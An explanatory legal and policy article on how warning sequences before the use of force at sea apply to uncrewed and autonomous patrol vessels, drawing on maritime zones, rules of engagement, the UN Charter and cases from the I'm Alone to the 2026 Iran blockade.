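# Warning Before Force: Rules for Uncrewed and Autonomous Vessels at Sea

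## What a warning sequence is and where uncrewed vessels meet it

A warning sequence is the series of steps a coast guard or navy takes to stop a ship at sea. The patrol first hails the ship, then warns it, then uses non-lethal means such as water cannon, and then fires warning shots. The last step is disabling fire, aimed at the ship's engine or steering gear and not at its crew. Patrol ship crews have long worked this way. States now also send out uncrewed surface vessels, some of which carry guns.

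In an ordinary case, a coast guard keeps an uncrewed patrol craft on station at night, ten nautical miles off its own coast, near an anchorage full of tankers. The craft's radar picks up a small, fast boat without lights, heading for the anchorage. A voice identifies the coast guard and orders the boat to stop, first over the radio and then over the craft's loudspeaker. The boat keeps coming. Its crew may be smugglers who have decided to run for it, or fishermen who have their radio off and can't hear the loudspeaker over their engine. The boat may carry explosives, and it too may be uncrewed. On a crewed cutter, the officer on the bridge would now decide what to do next, but whoever drafts the uncrewed craft's rules has to settle whether a person elsewhere or software makes that decision.

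### What each step is for

In the hail, the caller identifies itself and makes a request or gives an order by radio, loudspeaker, light or flag. The hail is mostly meant to inform, because people in a small boat at night may not know that they are near a government vessel or a closed area. It can also have a legal effect, because a coastal state must signal a ship to stop before it can use its right of "hot pursuit" to chase the ship out of its waters and arrest it further out. Under the U.S. Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), the pursuit begins only once the patrol has given that signal at a distance where the other ship can see or hear it.

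A warning adds to the order by stating what will happen if the other boat disobeys. It does little good unless the boat then has time to obey, and a heavy boat at speed needs some distance to stop. Non-lethal means, such as acoustic devices, water cannon and lines that foul a propeller, add pressure to obey, and some of them stop the boat outright. Stopping a boat this way is compulsion, meaning any act that physically makes a ship stop or turn. Although these devices are called non-lethal, they can still injure or kill.

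The next step is gunfire, which can be warning shots or disabling fire. A warning shot is a signal aimed to miss. The U.S. Navy takes the position that it is not a use of force under international law, whereas disabling fire clearly is. The Navy defines disabling fire narrowly, as fire under controlled conditions into a ship's rudder or propulsion, solely to stop it, after it has ignored spoken warnings or warning shots, where these were practicable. U.S. Coast Guard policy puts warning shots before disabling fire unless they would unreasonably endanger people or property nearby.

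Murray (2025), in *Change to Surface Use of Force (SUF) rules*, described how a crewed Coast Guard boat went through a warning sequence during a chase off Point Loma, California, on 11 March 2025. The crew turned on their lights and siren behind a recreational boat with five people on the back deck. The man at the helm looked round, opened the throttle, swerved, threw his phone overboard and turned for open water. The coxswain, the petty officer in charge of the Coast Guard boat, gave a warning, then used what Murray calls progressively more disruptive tactics. When those failed, he came alongside and had a crew member fire into the outboard motor. The engine died and nobody resisted the boarding. The boarding team found three more people in the cabin, making eight, two of them juveniles.

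Murray was writing for the Coast Guard's own news service about a policy the service wanted to promote, so the account is a success story, but it still shows who decides to use force. Until that month, a coxswain needed a flag officer's permission (a "Statement of No Objection") before using force on a boat that would not stop. The new policy let commanding officers and pursuit coxswains decide for themselves. The account also shows how much that decision depends on details seen at close range, such as a glance over the shoulder or a phone going into the water, and how much even a crew alongside may not see.

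The steps also sort innocent boats from hostile ones. An older appendix on guarding warships in port, National Academies Press' *Non-Lethal Weapons in the Architecture for Force Protection*, explains the reasoning using three rings around the ship. In the outer ring, the crew uses signs, lights and sirens to warn a boat off and to find out whether it is hostile or merely unaware. In the middle ring, the measures should be so intense that any innocent intruder would recognise the danger it was in. If a boat still enters the inner ring, the crew may presume it is hostile and may use lethal force. The appendix also gives a sailor eight escalating actions: assess, warn, threaten, intimidate, incapacitate, disable, damage, destroy.

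The inference behind the rings, that ignoring a warning is evidence of bad intent, holds only if an innocent crew would have noticed the warning, understood it and been able to act on it. A crew that never heard the hail will stay silent whether or not it is hostile. There may also be too little time to give every warning. The appendix gives the example of a craft doing 90 knots, which would cover the stretch from 2,000 to 1,000 yards out in about 20 seconds. Nobody can work through all eight rungs in that time, so real rules have to allow for skipping some.

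Reaching the end of the ladder does not by itself permit lethal force either. A Defense Media Network question-and-answer piece on non-lethal weapons described escalation as trying first to convince, then to deter, then to deny or disable, and after that using higher force only if the situation and the rules allow it. Its example was a boat of environmental protesters, which a navy is unlikely to have authority to sink merely because it failed to stop.

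There are two reasons for firing, and the boat in the opening case raises both. One is law enforcement, since the boat has disobeyed a lawful order and the patrol wants to stop it, even if it is running away. The other is self-defence, or defence of the tankers, against a boat that may be attacking. The steps can look identical to an observer, but they have to justify different things under different legal tests, which the next section covers.

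### Where the encounter happens, and between whom

Whether the patrol may stop the boat depends first on the boat's nationality and position. A ship's flag state is the country whose flag it is entitled to fly, normally because it is registered there. On the high seas, only the flag state may ordinarily enforce law against the ship. Nearer to land, the coastal state gains powers in zones set by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. These zones are measured from a baseline, usually the low-water line along the coast. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* that it accepts many of the provisions as customary law binding on everyone.

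| Zone | Distance from baseline | What the coastal state may enforce against a foreign merchant ship |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles | Its law in general, subject to limits such as the right of innocent passage (peaceful transit) |
| Contiguous zone | From 12 to 24 | Customs, tax, immigration and health law |
| Exclusive economic zone | From 12 to 200 | Law on fish, minerals and other natural resources |
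| High seas | Beyond the economic zone | Nothing by virtue of location; it needs the flag state's consent or an exception such as piracy |

So the opening case, at ten miles, is fairly easy for the coast guard. At sixty miles, suspicion of smuggling alone would not be enough to stop a foreign boat, though suspicion of illegal fishing would. According to the U.S. Navy, any state may board a boat in international waters if it has no nationality.

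The rules depend on the type of both the ship giving the warning and the ship receiving it. A warship belongs to a state's armed forces, bears that state's markings, sails under a commissioned officer and has a crew under military discipline. It is immune from other states' enforcement. If it breaks the rules in foreign territorial waters, the coastal state can complain or order it to leave, but cannot arrest it. Coast guard ships vary by country. The larger US cutters count as warships, while other countries' coast guards may be civilian agencies whose ships have their powers because they are clearly marked, on government service and authorised for the task. A merchant ship has no such immunity and no general power to stop other vessels.

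These definitions assume people on board. The U.S. Navy reads them as allowing a remote commander and crew. But the Law of the Sea Convention defines neither "ship" nor "vessel", and Fletcher and colleagues found too little agreement among states to consider the question settled. A later section covers how this affects an uncrewed vessel's right to stop others.

States also issue their forces rules of engagement (ROE), which set out when, where and how they may use force in military operations. The US also has rules for the use of force (RUF), which cover security and law enforcement tasks, mostly at home. Under the US standing ROE, a unit facing a hostile act or hostile intent (an imminent threat of force) may use all necessary means in proportion to the threat, and should warn first if time and circumstances permit. Under the standing RUF, force is a last resort and must be the minimum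 necessary, and warning shots inside US territorial seas are prohibited except in defined cases such as protecting naval vessels. A Navy crew working under Coast Guard control follows the Coast Guard's policy on warning shots and disabling fire instead of either set of rules. The same gun on the same vessel may therefore be subject to three different sets of permissions, and software controlling it would have to identify which one applies at the time.

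### Remote control and autonomous functions

"Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard. A person ashore may steer by video link, software may steer, or the two may take turns. SWZ Maritime's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships* (2026) describes the usual scale, from automation with a crew aboard, through remote control, to ships whose software makes the decisions. The scale is a poor guide for writing rules on force because it treats the whole ship as having one level of autonomy.

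The code that article reports, adopted in 2026 by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, does better. Kasimatis, in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, explains that it applies to individual functions as well as to whole ships, and that a master remains responsible and able to intervene even when not on board. The code is voluntary and, as the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) notes, covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. It does not govern patrol craft, but its method of treating functions individually can be used for them too.

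An autonomous function is a single task that the vessel performs without a person directing each action. Steering, spotting a contact, classifying it, playing a recorded hail, keeping a gun trained on a moving boat and firing can each be automated independently of the others. A craft can steer itself around its patrol area for days while still needing a person ashore to look through the sight and fire its gun. Another could have a person at the helm and software firing the gun, which would be far more contentious even though the vessel would look less autonomous to an observer.

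News reports often blur the distinction between remotely operated and autonomous weapons. A headline in Udinmwen (2026), *Ukraine's Sargan-3000 turned a remote weapon turret into the key weapon*, called two boats "autonomous naval drones" but also credited the win to a remote weapon turret. Such a turret, or remote weapon station, is a gun mount that an operator can aim and fire from a console elsewhere, so its presence is not evidence that software chose the target.

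Most uncrewed naval craft still allow some remote operation, according to Fletcher and colleagues, but this requires a working link. The Russian newspaper Izvestia, quoted in TWZ's *Russia Just Made Its First Successful Drone Boat Attack*, said the difficulty of transmitting a reliable radio signal limits how far such boats can go. Navies want more autonomous functions partly for this reason. An unreliable link also complicates a warning sequence, because it may fail after the warning but before the person who must approve the next step has answered.

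### Uncrewed vessels in service in late 2026

Many uncrewed vessels now at sea only observe. Between April and November 2026, the US Coast Guard ran six 33-foot wind- and solar-powered Saildrone Voyagers on the Great Lakes. According to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026), they sent weather data and information on boat traffic to command centres so that crewed boats could concentrate on rescue and law enforcement. The US Navy is buying larger craft. It ordered 30 medium uncrewed vessels in September (Trevithick 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*), and one was on its first deployment by late October (Seck 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*).

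The Navy's 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) is more relevant to warning sequences. Its operators either drive it manually or give it a radar target to follow, and its division commander has said it can do escort and surveillance. On 17 July 2026 it took part in the sinking of the decommissioned USS Peleliu off Hawaii. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reported this as the craft's first live fire. The ship had no crew to hail and could not obey or disobey a warning, so the exercise tested the weapon but not the decision to fire.

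The combat experience with uncrewed vessels is in attack. Barrett also reported that three uncrewed Corsairs had struck the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas earlier that summer, the first American use of such craft in combat. Ukraine has carried out attacks like this for years and on a much larger scale. Its National Security and Defense Council, in *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), claims ranges of up to 1,500 km for its uncrewed boats. Russia has built its own and hit the Ukrainian ship Simferopol with one in August 2025.

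On 12 September 2026 the Ukrainian Navy announced what it called the first battle between uncrewed boats. *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) identified the loser as an improved Zafir, a small, fast Russian boat meant for explosive attacks. The winner, a Sargan-3000, sank it with a 12.7 mm machine gun on a remote weapon station. *The first USV duel* (2026), an analysis on the defence site Warsight, leaves open whether the footage shows an unscripted clash or an opportunistic encounter. Either way, this was combat between two states at war, not an attempt to stop and board a boat.

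The two craft in that fight illustrate the difference between vessels that can follow a warning sequence and vessels that cannot. The Zafir is a one-way attack boat that explodes when it hits its target. An operator may be able to call it off while the link holds, but it has no intermediate measure to use between approaching and exploding, so it cannot follow a warning sequence. A patrol craft can follow one if it has a loudspeaker, lights, some non-lethal device and a gun that someone can aim at an engine. The steps open to a boat depend on what it carries rather than on its hull. Sutton lists Sargan-3000 variants with a machine gun, with anti-aircraft missiles and with jamming equipment.

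A one-way boat may also be the vessel that a patrol has to warn. On 20 August 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Fighter jets help destroy Russian drone boat near European offshore gas platform* (2026), the Romanian coast guard found one full of explosives a few hundred metres from a gas platform where several hundred people were working. A Romanian F-16 disabled it with cannon fire so that disposal experts could blow it up. Hailing such a boat reaches nobody unless its remote operator is listening, and a patrol craft's rules have to allow for that without assuming that every silent boat carries explosives.

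Many published accounts from 2026 thus describe uncrewed vessels that watch or attack, but few describe ones that order a ship to stop and then make it stop, although Singapore's navy, described in a later section, has put uncrewed craft on patrol. For vessels that stop ships, the drafter has to say which steps a machine may take, in what order, and on whose decision. In the opening case, the software might well send the hail without asking anyone. A shot into the engine might need human authorisation, which is a recorded decision by a named person that permits one step against one vessel for a limited time. If so, the rules also have to say what the craft does when the boat is 20 seconds away and nobody has answered the request.

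## Deciding which law governs the encounter

A boat that will not stop for a patrol may be a suspect, an attacker or an enemy, and a different body of law applies to each. The drafter has to decide which law governs before writing any of the steps, because that law determines the duty to warn, the lawful targets and even the meaning of "necessary".

Law enforcement is action by a state against people suspected of breaking its own laws or rules it has agreed with other states. Self-defence is force used to repel an attack. Armed conflict is fighting between states, or sustained fighting between a state and an organised armed group. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits whom and what the parties may attack and binds both sides, whoever started the fighting.

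Nobody can tell from a radar screen whether two states are at war, although a person watching a video feed can often judge whether a boat is attacking. Governments usually decide whether to resort to force at the strategic level, as Just Security's *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (2026) points out, and the people operating the ships work from the guidance they receive. Before an uncrewed craft leaves port, someone ashore therefore has to decide which law will govern its encounters. Self-defence is the exception, because the need for it can arise during an arrest or a war patrol.

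### What the UN Charter forbids and permits

Under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, states must not threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. A patrol can therefore, in principle, breach the article by making a threat over the radio.

The Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on force. Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has acted, and the state must immediately report its measures to the Council. Under Article 42, the Council can itself authorise action by air, sea or land forces, including blockades, if it considers milder measures inadequate. The ban also does not apply where a state consents, as when a flag state agrees to a boarding.

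Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under another treaty. Article 301 of the Law of the Sea Convention (UNCLOS) also requires states to respect the ban on force when they exercise their rights under the convention. A coastal state's powers in its maritime zones therefore do not exempt it from Article 2(4) of the Charter.

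Article 2(4)'s ban on force does not mention ships. Helmersen argues in *The use of force against neutral ships outside territorial waters* that the ban must cover them, because Article 42 treats a blockade as a measure involving armed force, which would make no sense if force against shipping fell outside the ban. Most writers agree and regard the flag state as the victim. A minority argues that boarding a ship cannot breach the article because a ship is not part of its flag state's territory.

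If the boat near the tankers flies a foreign flag, unjustified gunfire could wrong a foreign state as well as the people aboard. If it belongs to the coast guard's own nationals, Article 2(4) does not apply, but national law and human rights law still do. Article 51 also concerns states. A patrol crew that shoots back at a gunman on a smuggling boat acts under national law and its own rules of engagement, and nobody has to show that one state attacked another.

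### Three meanings of necessity and proportionality

All three bodies of law require force to be necessary and proportionate, but those words refer to different comparisons in each, which causes trouble.

| Governing law | Necessity | Proportionality | Warning before force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | Milder ways of stopping the boat have failed or clearly would fail | Harm risked, including to the suspects, against the enforcement aim | Required, and repeated as the force increases |
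| Self-defence | An attack is under way or imminent, and nothing short of force will repel it | Force used against the attack being repelled | Required if there is time |
| Armed conflict | The force helps to defeat the enemy, is aimed at a military objective and uses no forbidden method | Expected harm to civilians against the concrete and direct military advantage expected | None for enemy warships; generally required before attacking a merchant ship for refusing to stop |

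States disagree about the word "imminent" in the self-defence row, since Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs". For law enforcement, the most quoted formula is that force must be "unavoidable, reasonable and necessary". It comes from the *Guyana v. Suriname* decision, the text of which is the United Nations' *Award in the arbitration regarding the delimitation of the maritime boundary* (2007).

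Suppose a shot would certainly stop a boat and would probably kill one of the two people in it. If they are suspected of smuggling cigarettes, the shot is disproportionate, because a life outweighs seizing the cigarettes. If they are seconds from driving explosives into a tanker, it is probably proportionate, because of the harm the attack would do. If they are enemy sailors in a war, their deaths do not count in the proportionality calculation, and the commander has to weigh only the civilians who might be hit, such as the crew of a fishing boat behind them. Software that applied the same proportionality test to all three cases would get at least two of them wrong.

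### One fleeing boat under each body of law

If a boat ten miles offshore hears an order to stop and runs for the open sea at 30 knots, law enforcement officers can treat its flight as evidence that the crew has something to hide, but flight by itself endangers nobody. The patrol has to signal, order and warn, and keep warning as it moves to stronger measures. Even then, the international tribunal in *M/V Saiga*, a 1999 case covered in the next section, treated force as a last resort. Sometimes the lawful outcome is that the boat escapes and the coast guard sends its description to the next port.

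Under the law of self-defence, the patrol has no grounds to fire on the same boat while it is leaving. The patrol has grounds if the boat turns back towards the tankers and speeds up, but it should warn first if there is time. The duty to warn lapses if a warning would take up the only seconds in which a shot could still work. If the boat turns away again, firing at it for having come close would be punishment, not self-defence. The patrol could then justify firing only with evidence that the boat was circling for another run.

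In an armed conflict, the rules depend on what the boat is. The patrol may attack an enemy naval boat without warning, even while it flees, as long as it has not surrendered. A neutral merchant vessel, one whose flag state is outside the conflict, has much more protection. The *San Remo Manual*, an influential but non-binding 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare, permits an attack on such a vessel suspected of running a blockade only if, after a warning, the vessel "intentionally and clearly" refuses to stop or resists capture. Helmersen lists other grounds for attacking a neutral merchant vessel, such as its making an effective contribution to the enemy's military action.

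Those two adverbs matter to anyone automating the sequence, because silence doesn't prove refusal in wartime any more than it does in peacetime. An uncrewed craft needs some evidence that a merchant crew received and understood the warning before treating disobedience as refusal.

When the drafter is unsure which law applies, the law enforcement rules are usually the safer default, because a patrol that gives a warning the law did not require has seldom broken any law. The rules still have to let the patrol break off the warning sequence at any point to act in self-defence, or a one-way attack boat may reach its target while the patrol is still hailing it.

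### How tribunals separate policing from a threat of force

States tend to describe their own actions at sea as policing. Courts have not settled on a single test for when to accept that description.

In *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, decided by the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1998, Spain complained that Canada had used force against the Spanish trawler *Estai* on the high seas. Canada had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation excluding disputes over its fisheries conservation measures and their enforcement. Spain argued that force against a foreign fishing vessel on the high seas breached Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and so could not count as enforcement.

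The Court disagreed. It held that boarding, inspection, arrest and "minimum use of force for those purposes" were all part of the ordinary concept of enforcing such measures, and it dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. States have since cited the judgment as proof that using force for policing at sea falls outside Article 2(4). The judgment is weaker support than they claim, because the Court was interpreting the wording of Canada's reservation and never ruled that the arrest was lawful.

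Suriname relied on that judgment when it argued *Guyana v. Suriname*, the most useful case for someone scripting a hail. Guyana had licensed a company, CGX, to explore for oil in seabed that Suriname also claimed. Shortly after midnight one night in June 2000, two Surinamese navy gunboats approached the company's drilling rig, the *C.E. Thornton*, and shone searchlights on it. Major Jones of the Surinamese forces said he radioed the rig that it was in Suriname's waters without permission and must stop work and leave within 12 hours. He said he also warned the crew that if they did not comply, the consequences would be theirs.

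The rig's crew replied that they did not know they were in Surinamese waters and asked where they should go. Jones told them to withdraw to Guyana's waters, and extended the deadline to 24 hours when they said they needed time to get under way. Nobody fired, and the gunboats left after about an hour. The rig's managers decided to evacuate.

Suriname presented this as ordinary policing. It had a mining decree that made unlicensed work a crime, it had consulted its Attorney General beforehand, and one of the patrol captains testified that he had removed unlicensed fishermen in much the same way on at least 30 patrols. Jones said he had no orders to use force, no suitable weapons and no intention of boarding. But the rig supervisor, Edward Netterville, testified that he understood the message to mean the gunboat crews would feel free to use armed force if the rig stayed. He had never encountered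 anything like it in over forty years in the industry.

The tribunal accepted that police may use force at sea if it is "unavoidable, reasonable and necessary". But it found that Suriname's action "seemed more akin to a threat of military action" than to law enforcement, and so breached the Charter and UNCLOS. It relied mainly on testimony from Netterville and the rig's area manager, and so gave more weight to what the crew reasonably understood than to what the major intended. Suriname argued in the alternative that it was taking countermeasures against a wrong by Guyana. The tribunal rejected this too, because countermeasures may not involve force.

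The tribunal's reasoning is short and doesn't say which fact was decisive. The deadline, the gunboats, the vague "consequences" and the boundary dispute all supported finding a threat of force. Patrols constantly tell fishing boats to leave or face arrest, and it would be odd to treat each of those warnings as a threat of war. The difference may be that a fishing crew threatened with arrest knows what will happen if it stays, and that the rig held a licence from a rival state. Helmersen cites factors listed by the legal scholar Tom Ruys: political context, intensity, whether the incidents recur, whether police or military forces act, and how senior the decision-maker is. Even by those factors, the award sets a low bar for finding a threat.

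A recorded hail should name the authority, the suspected offence and the specific lawful step that will follow, such as boarding and inspection. It should avoid phrases like "face the consequences". A grey naval craft with a gun and nobody aboard to answer questions will probably need more careful wording than a white coast guard cutter.

The Kerch Strait case, which has been running since 2019, shows that the classification can change within a single encounter. On 24 November 2018, Ukraine sent two navy gunboats and a navy tug, the *Nikopol*, *Berdyansk* and *Yani Kapu*, from Odesa towards its ports on the Sea of Azov, which ships can enter only through the strait. Russian vessels told them that the approach was temporarily closed and that they would be crossing Russia's border unlawfully. The Ukrainians gave up and turned away, and the Russians then ordered them to stop. When they kept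 going, Russian forces fired on them and seized all three vessels with 24 people aboard. UNN's *Russia withdrew from the arbitration process regarding the seizure of Ukrainian ships* reports that three people were wounded.

The label matters here because UNCLOS lets states exclude disputes about "military activities" from compulsory arbitration, and both Russia and Ukraine had done so. Each side therefore had reason to take an unexpected position. Russia told the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) that the incident was military, although it was prosecuting the crews for a border offence. Ukraine said it was not, although its warships had come under fire. In May 2019 ITLOS took the provisional view that this looked like force used in law enforcement, and ordered Russia to release the ships and sailors.

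The arbitral tribunal reached a different answer in June 2022. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), which administers the case, the tribunal unanimously found that the events were military activities until some point after the Ukrainian vessels left their anchorage, and that what followed the arrest was not. The ruling concerns jurisdiction, not whether the shooting was lawful. Five arbitrators with full pleadings could not fix the exact moment of the change and left it to be decided later, which is a good reason for a vessel's log to record the time of every order, manoeuvre and shot.

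Procedural disputes then delayed the case for years. Russia successfully challenged two arbitrators in March 2024, objected to how ITLOS's president replaced them, and suspended its participation that August. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on the Objection to the Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal* (2025) reports that the tribunal rejected the objection by four votes to one. According to RAPSI's *Назначен новый арбитр в споре Украины и РФ из-за инцидента* (2026), Russia announced in August 2025 that it was leaving the proceedings, citing procedural violations and distrust of the arbitrators.

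Two more arbitrators withdrew, and ITLOS's *New Arbitrator Appointed in the Arbitral Proceedings Instituted by Ukraine* (2026) announced the latest replacement in July. The two-day hearing on the merits opened behind closed doors in The Hague on 30 November 2026, according to BlackSeaNews' *Захоплення Росією українських кораблів у 2018 році*. UNN's *У Гаазі розпочали розгляд справи про незаконне затримання росією українських моряків* (2026) reports that Ukraine wants the tribunal to hold Russia responsible for seizing the ships and the sailors. The tribunal has not yet issued its award.

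### How grave an attack must be

A state that suffers unlawful force at sea does not automatically gain the right to respond with force. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ found that only "the most grave forms" of force amount to an armed attack, which triggers the right of self-defense under Article 51. The court judged gravity by the scale and effects of the force, and said that a mere frontier incident would not qualify.

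The Court applied that distinction to ships in *Oil Platforms* (2003). During the Iran-Iraq war, the United States had put Kuwaiti tankers under its own flag to protect them. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of them, the *Sea Isle City*, in Kuwaiti waters. The United States blamed Iran, destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response and claimed self-defence. The Court was not satisfied that Iran had fired the missile. It also noted that a missile launched from so far away could not have been aimed at that particular ship, only programmed to hit something in the area. In its view, this strike and the other incidents did not amount to an armed attack on the United States, even taken together.

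The Court left open the possibility that the mining of even one military vessel might be enough to justify a response. But it found that the later American strikes on platforms, which followed the mining of a US frigate, were disproportionate to that one incident.

The United States has never accepted the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack. According to Just Security, it holds that any unlawful use of force gives rise to a right of self-defence, and that an attack on a US-flagged merchant ship is an attack on the United States. The same missile strike could therefore justify, in the American view, a response that the ICJ would call unlawful. Allies that share an uncrewed vessel, or a set of rules for one, would have to choose a threshold for self-defence, and the ICJ's stricter one is less likely to put any of them in breach of the law.

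### Firing on neutral ships in the Iran blockade

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. The United States declared a blockade of Iran's ports, effective from 13 April. A blockade is a wartime operation to stop ships of all nations from reaching or leaving an enemy's coast. By 11 June, US Central Command, the military headquarters for the region, said its forces had disabled nine ships and turned back 135, up from five and 121 ten days earlier. Some of the disabled ships flew the flags of states outside the war, including Gambia, Botswana and Palau, and one attack killed three Indian sailors.

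Judged only by the law of naval warfare, the blockade looks sound. Rogiers (2026), in *A Blockade by the Book*, checked it against the accepted conditions. The United States had declared it publicly, had enough ships and aircraft to make it effective, appeared from the available evidence to apply it to all flags, let humanitarian cargo through subject to inspection, and did not close off neutral ports. President Trump had first announced a blockade of the whole strait, which would have cut off six neutral states, but Central Command narrowed it to Iranian ports within a day.

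Specialists still disagree about whether a blockade must be proportionate. The *San Remo Manual* forbids a blockade whose damage to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the US Defense Department's manual agrees. The newer *Newport Manual* rejects that test on the ground that a blockade is not an "attack". Rogiers thought that proportionality did not make this blockade unlawful under either view, at least as things stood in June.

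Just Security objects that the right to fire on neutral blockade runners dates from a time when states could lawfully go to war as a matter of policy. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter ended that, and its exceptions do not include enforcing a blockade. The United States may have had a dispute with Iran, but Gambia had attacked nobody, so self-defence could not justify firing a missile into a Gambian ship. If, as the United States maintained over the *Sea Isle City*, hitting a flagged merchant ship is an attack on its flag state, then the United States has attacked several uninvolved countries. On this view even the threat to fire is unlawful. Just Security also considers the war itself a breach of the Charter, which would make the blockade unlawful towards Iran too.

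Helmersen reached a similar conclusion in 2022. He argues that an operation has to satisfy both the Charter and the law of armed conflict. Self-defence might then justify stopping a neutral ship on specific evidence that it was helping the enemy, but a blockade outside territorial waters stops ships regardless of what they are doing. He also found that other states had protested against the few modern attempts to enforce such a blockade.

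Most specialists in the law of armed conflict, and most military manuals, take the contrary view that the laws of war and neutrality govern large-scale force at sea. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a leading scholar of naval warfare, wrote that the legality of a blockade "may not be doubted" if it complies with the rules of warfare. Supporters of this view can add that a state under attack would be badly placed if it had to let neutral tankers finance its attacker. Rogiers does not support them on this point, because he expressly set aside the legality of going to war.

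The critics have the better argument on the Charter's text, because nobody has identified an exception that covers the neutral flag state. But navies have kept the old rule in their manuals, and a drafter working for a navy will probably inherit it. A rule that requires both a refused warning and evidence against the particular ship at least narrows the difference between the two positions.

The extension that the United States announced on 16 April has a weaker legal basis. Under it, the United States claimed a wartime right to stop ships anywhere outside neutral territory if they were Iranian, carried contraband (goods useful to the enemy's war effort) or were under US Treasury sanctions. Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* accepts a basis in the law of war for capturing Iranian ships and some contraband, but finds none for enforcing sanctions, which are domestic law.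 Article 110 of UNCLOS lists the few peacetime grounds for boarding a foreign ship on the high seas, and evading another country's sanctions is not one of them.

US forces boarded the tanker *Tifani* in the Bay of Bengal on 21 April, thousands of miles from Iran, and the Pentagon did not make clear whether it was acting under wartime or peacetime powers. A remote operator given a target list that mixed the two legal grounds could not know which warning to give, or what to do if the ship refused to comply.

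### The strikes on suspected drug boats

In the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, the disagreement is about whether an armed conflict exists. On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a speedboat that it said was carrying drugs from Venezuela, killing 11 people. By the end of that year the US government had announced about 35 such strikes and at least 115 deaths, and the strikes continued into 2026. For decades the US Coast Guard had handled boats like these as a police matter, with warnings, disabling fire and arrests.

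The Trump administration told Congress in the autumn of 2025 that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, several of which it had designated as terrorist organisations. It treats the people in the boats as unlawful combatants. Supporters point out that the cartels are organised and heavily armed, and that drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. If the classification is right, a boat carrying the enemy's forces or supplies may be a lawful target, and those who fire on it may not have to warn it first.

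Most international lawyers who have commented reject the classification. A conflict between a state and a non-state group requires an organised armed group and sustained armed violence between the two sides. Selling drugs, however harmful, is not armed violence against the United States, and the boats were not shooting at anyone. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in October 2025 that the strikes violated human rights law and should stop. On this view, the boats are like the fleeing boat in the earlier example, and killing the people in them without an imminent threat to life is unlawful. Self-defence is even harder to claim if, as the US press reported, the first boat had turned back before the strike.

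The administration's arguments are also hard to reconcile. Officials maintained that the strikes were not "hostilities" under the US law that limits presidential wars, partly because uncrewed aircraft fired most of the weapons from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. That argument may resolve a question about Congress's powers, but it makes it harder to say that the boats were attacking or that the two sides were fighting each other.

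Even if this were a war, some strikes could still be unlawful. On 2 September US forces hit the wreck a second time and killed two survivors of the first attack. The administration defended the second strike as lawful. But the law of armed conflict protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, so even an uncrewed craft set to "armed conflict" needs a rule against firing on people in the water.

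## The order of steps that courts have required

UNCLOS has no express rule on how much force a patrol may use to arrest a ship or what steps must come first. The law enforcement sequence comes mainly from three disputes over patrols that fired on civilian ships, decided against the patrol in 1935, 1962 and 1999. Two commissioners settled the first under a treaty between their governments, a commission of inquiry reported on the second, and a court decided the third.

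### The *I'm Alone*: a full set of warnings and an unlawful sinking

The *I'm Alone* was a Canadian-registered schooner that smuggled liquor into the United States during Prohibition. A 1924 treaty with Britain let American officers board British ships within an hour's sailing of the coast if they suspected them of smuggling liquor. On 20 March 1929 the US Coast Guard cutter *Wolcott* chased the schooner away from the Louisiana shore. Norris (2015), in *Rum Row*, used logs, affidavits and the memoir of the schooner's captain, Jack Randell, to reconstruct what happened next.

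The *Wolcott*'s commander, Frank Paul, went aboard to talk, and Randell said he would rather see the schooner sunk than let anyone board it to search. Paul returned to his cutter, signalled the schooner to stop, gave 15 minutes' notice and hoisted the flags that mean "I intend to commence firing". He fired three blanks across the bow and then live rounds into the sails and rigging until his gun jammed. He then followed the schooner for two nights.

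A second cutter, the *Dexter*, arrived on the morning of 22 March. Its commander, A.W. Powell, ordered the schooner to stop at 8:04, fired a blank at 8:13 and put a shot across the bow two minutes later. At 8:22 his crew opened fire with cannon, rifles and pistols from less than 200 yards. Powell paused to repeat the order, Randell refused again, and the gunners then aimed at the hull. The schooner sank at 9:03 in rough seas, more than 200 miles from the US coast. One of its crew, Leon Mainguy, drowned.

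Canada brought a claim, which one commissioner from each country heard. The United Nations' *S.S. "I'm Alone"* (1935) reproduces their reports. The commissioners assumed for the sake of argument that the United States had been entitled to chase the schooner and that its account of the facts was true. Even so, the cutters could use only "necessary and reasonable force" to board and search the schooner and bring it into port. If that force had incidentally sunk the schooner, the Coast Guard might have been "entirely blameless". But the United States admitted that the sinking was intentional, and the commissioners found nothing in the treaty or in international law to justify it.

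They awarded nothing for the ship or its cargo because a group of Americans had secretly owned and run the ship. But they recommended an apology, $25,000 for Canada, and a slightly larger sum for the captain and crew, including $10,185 for Mainguy's family.

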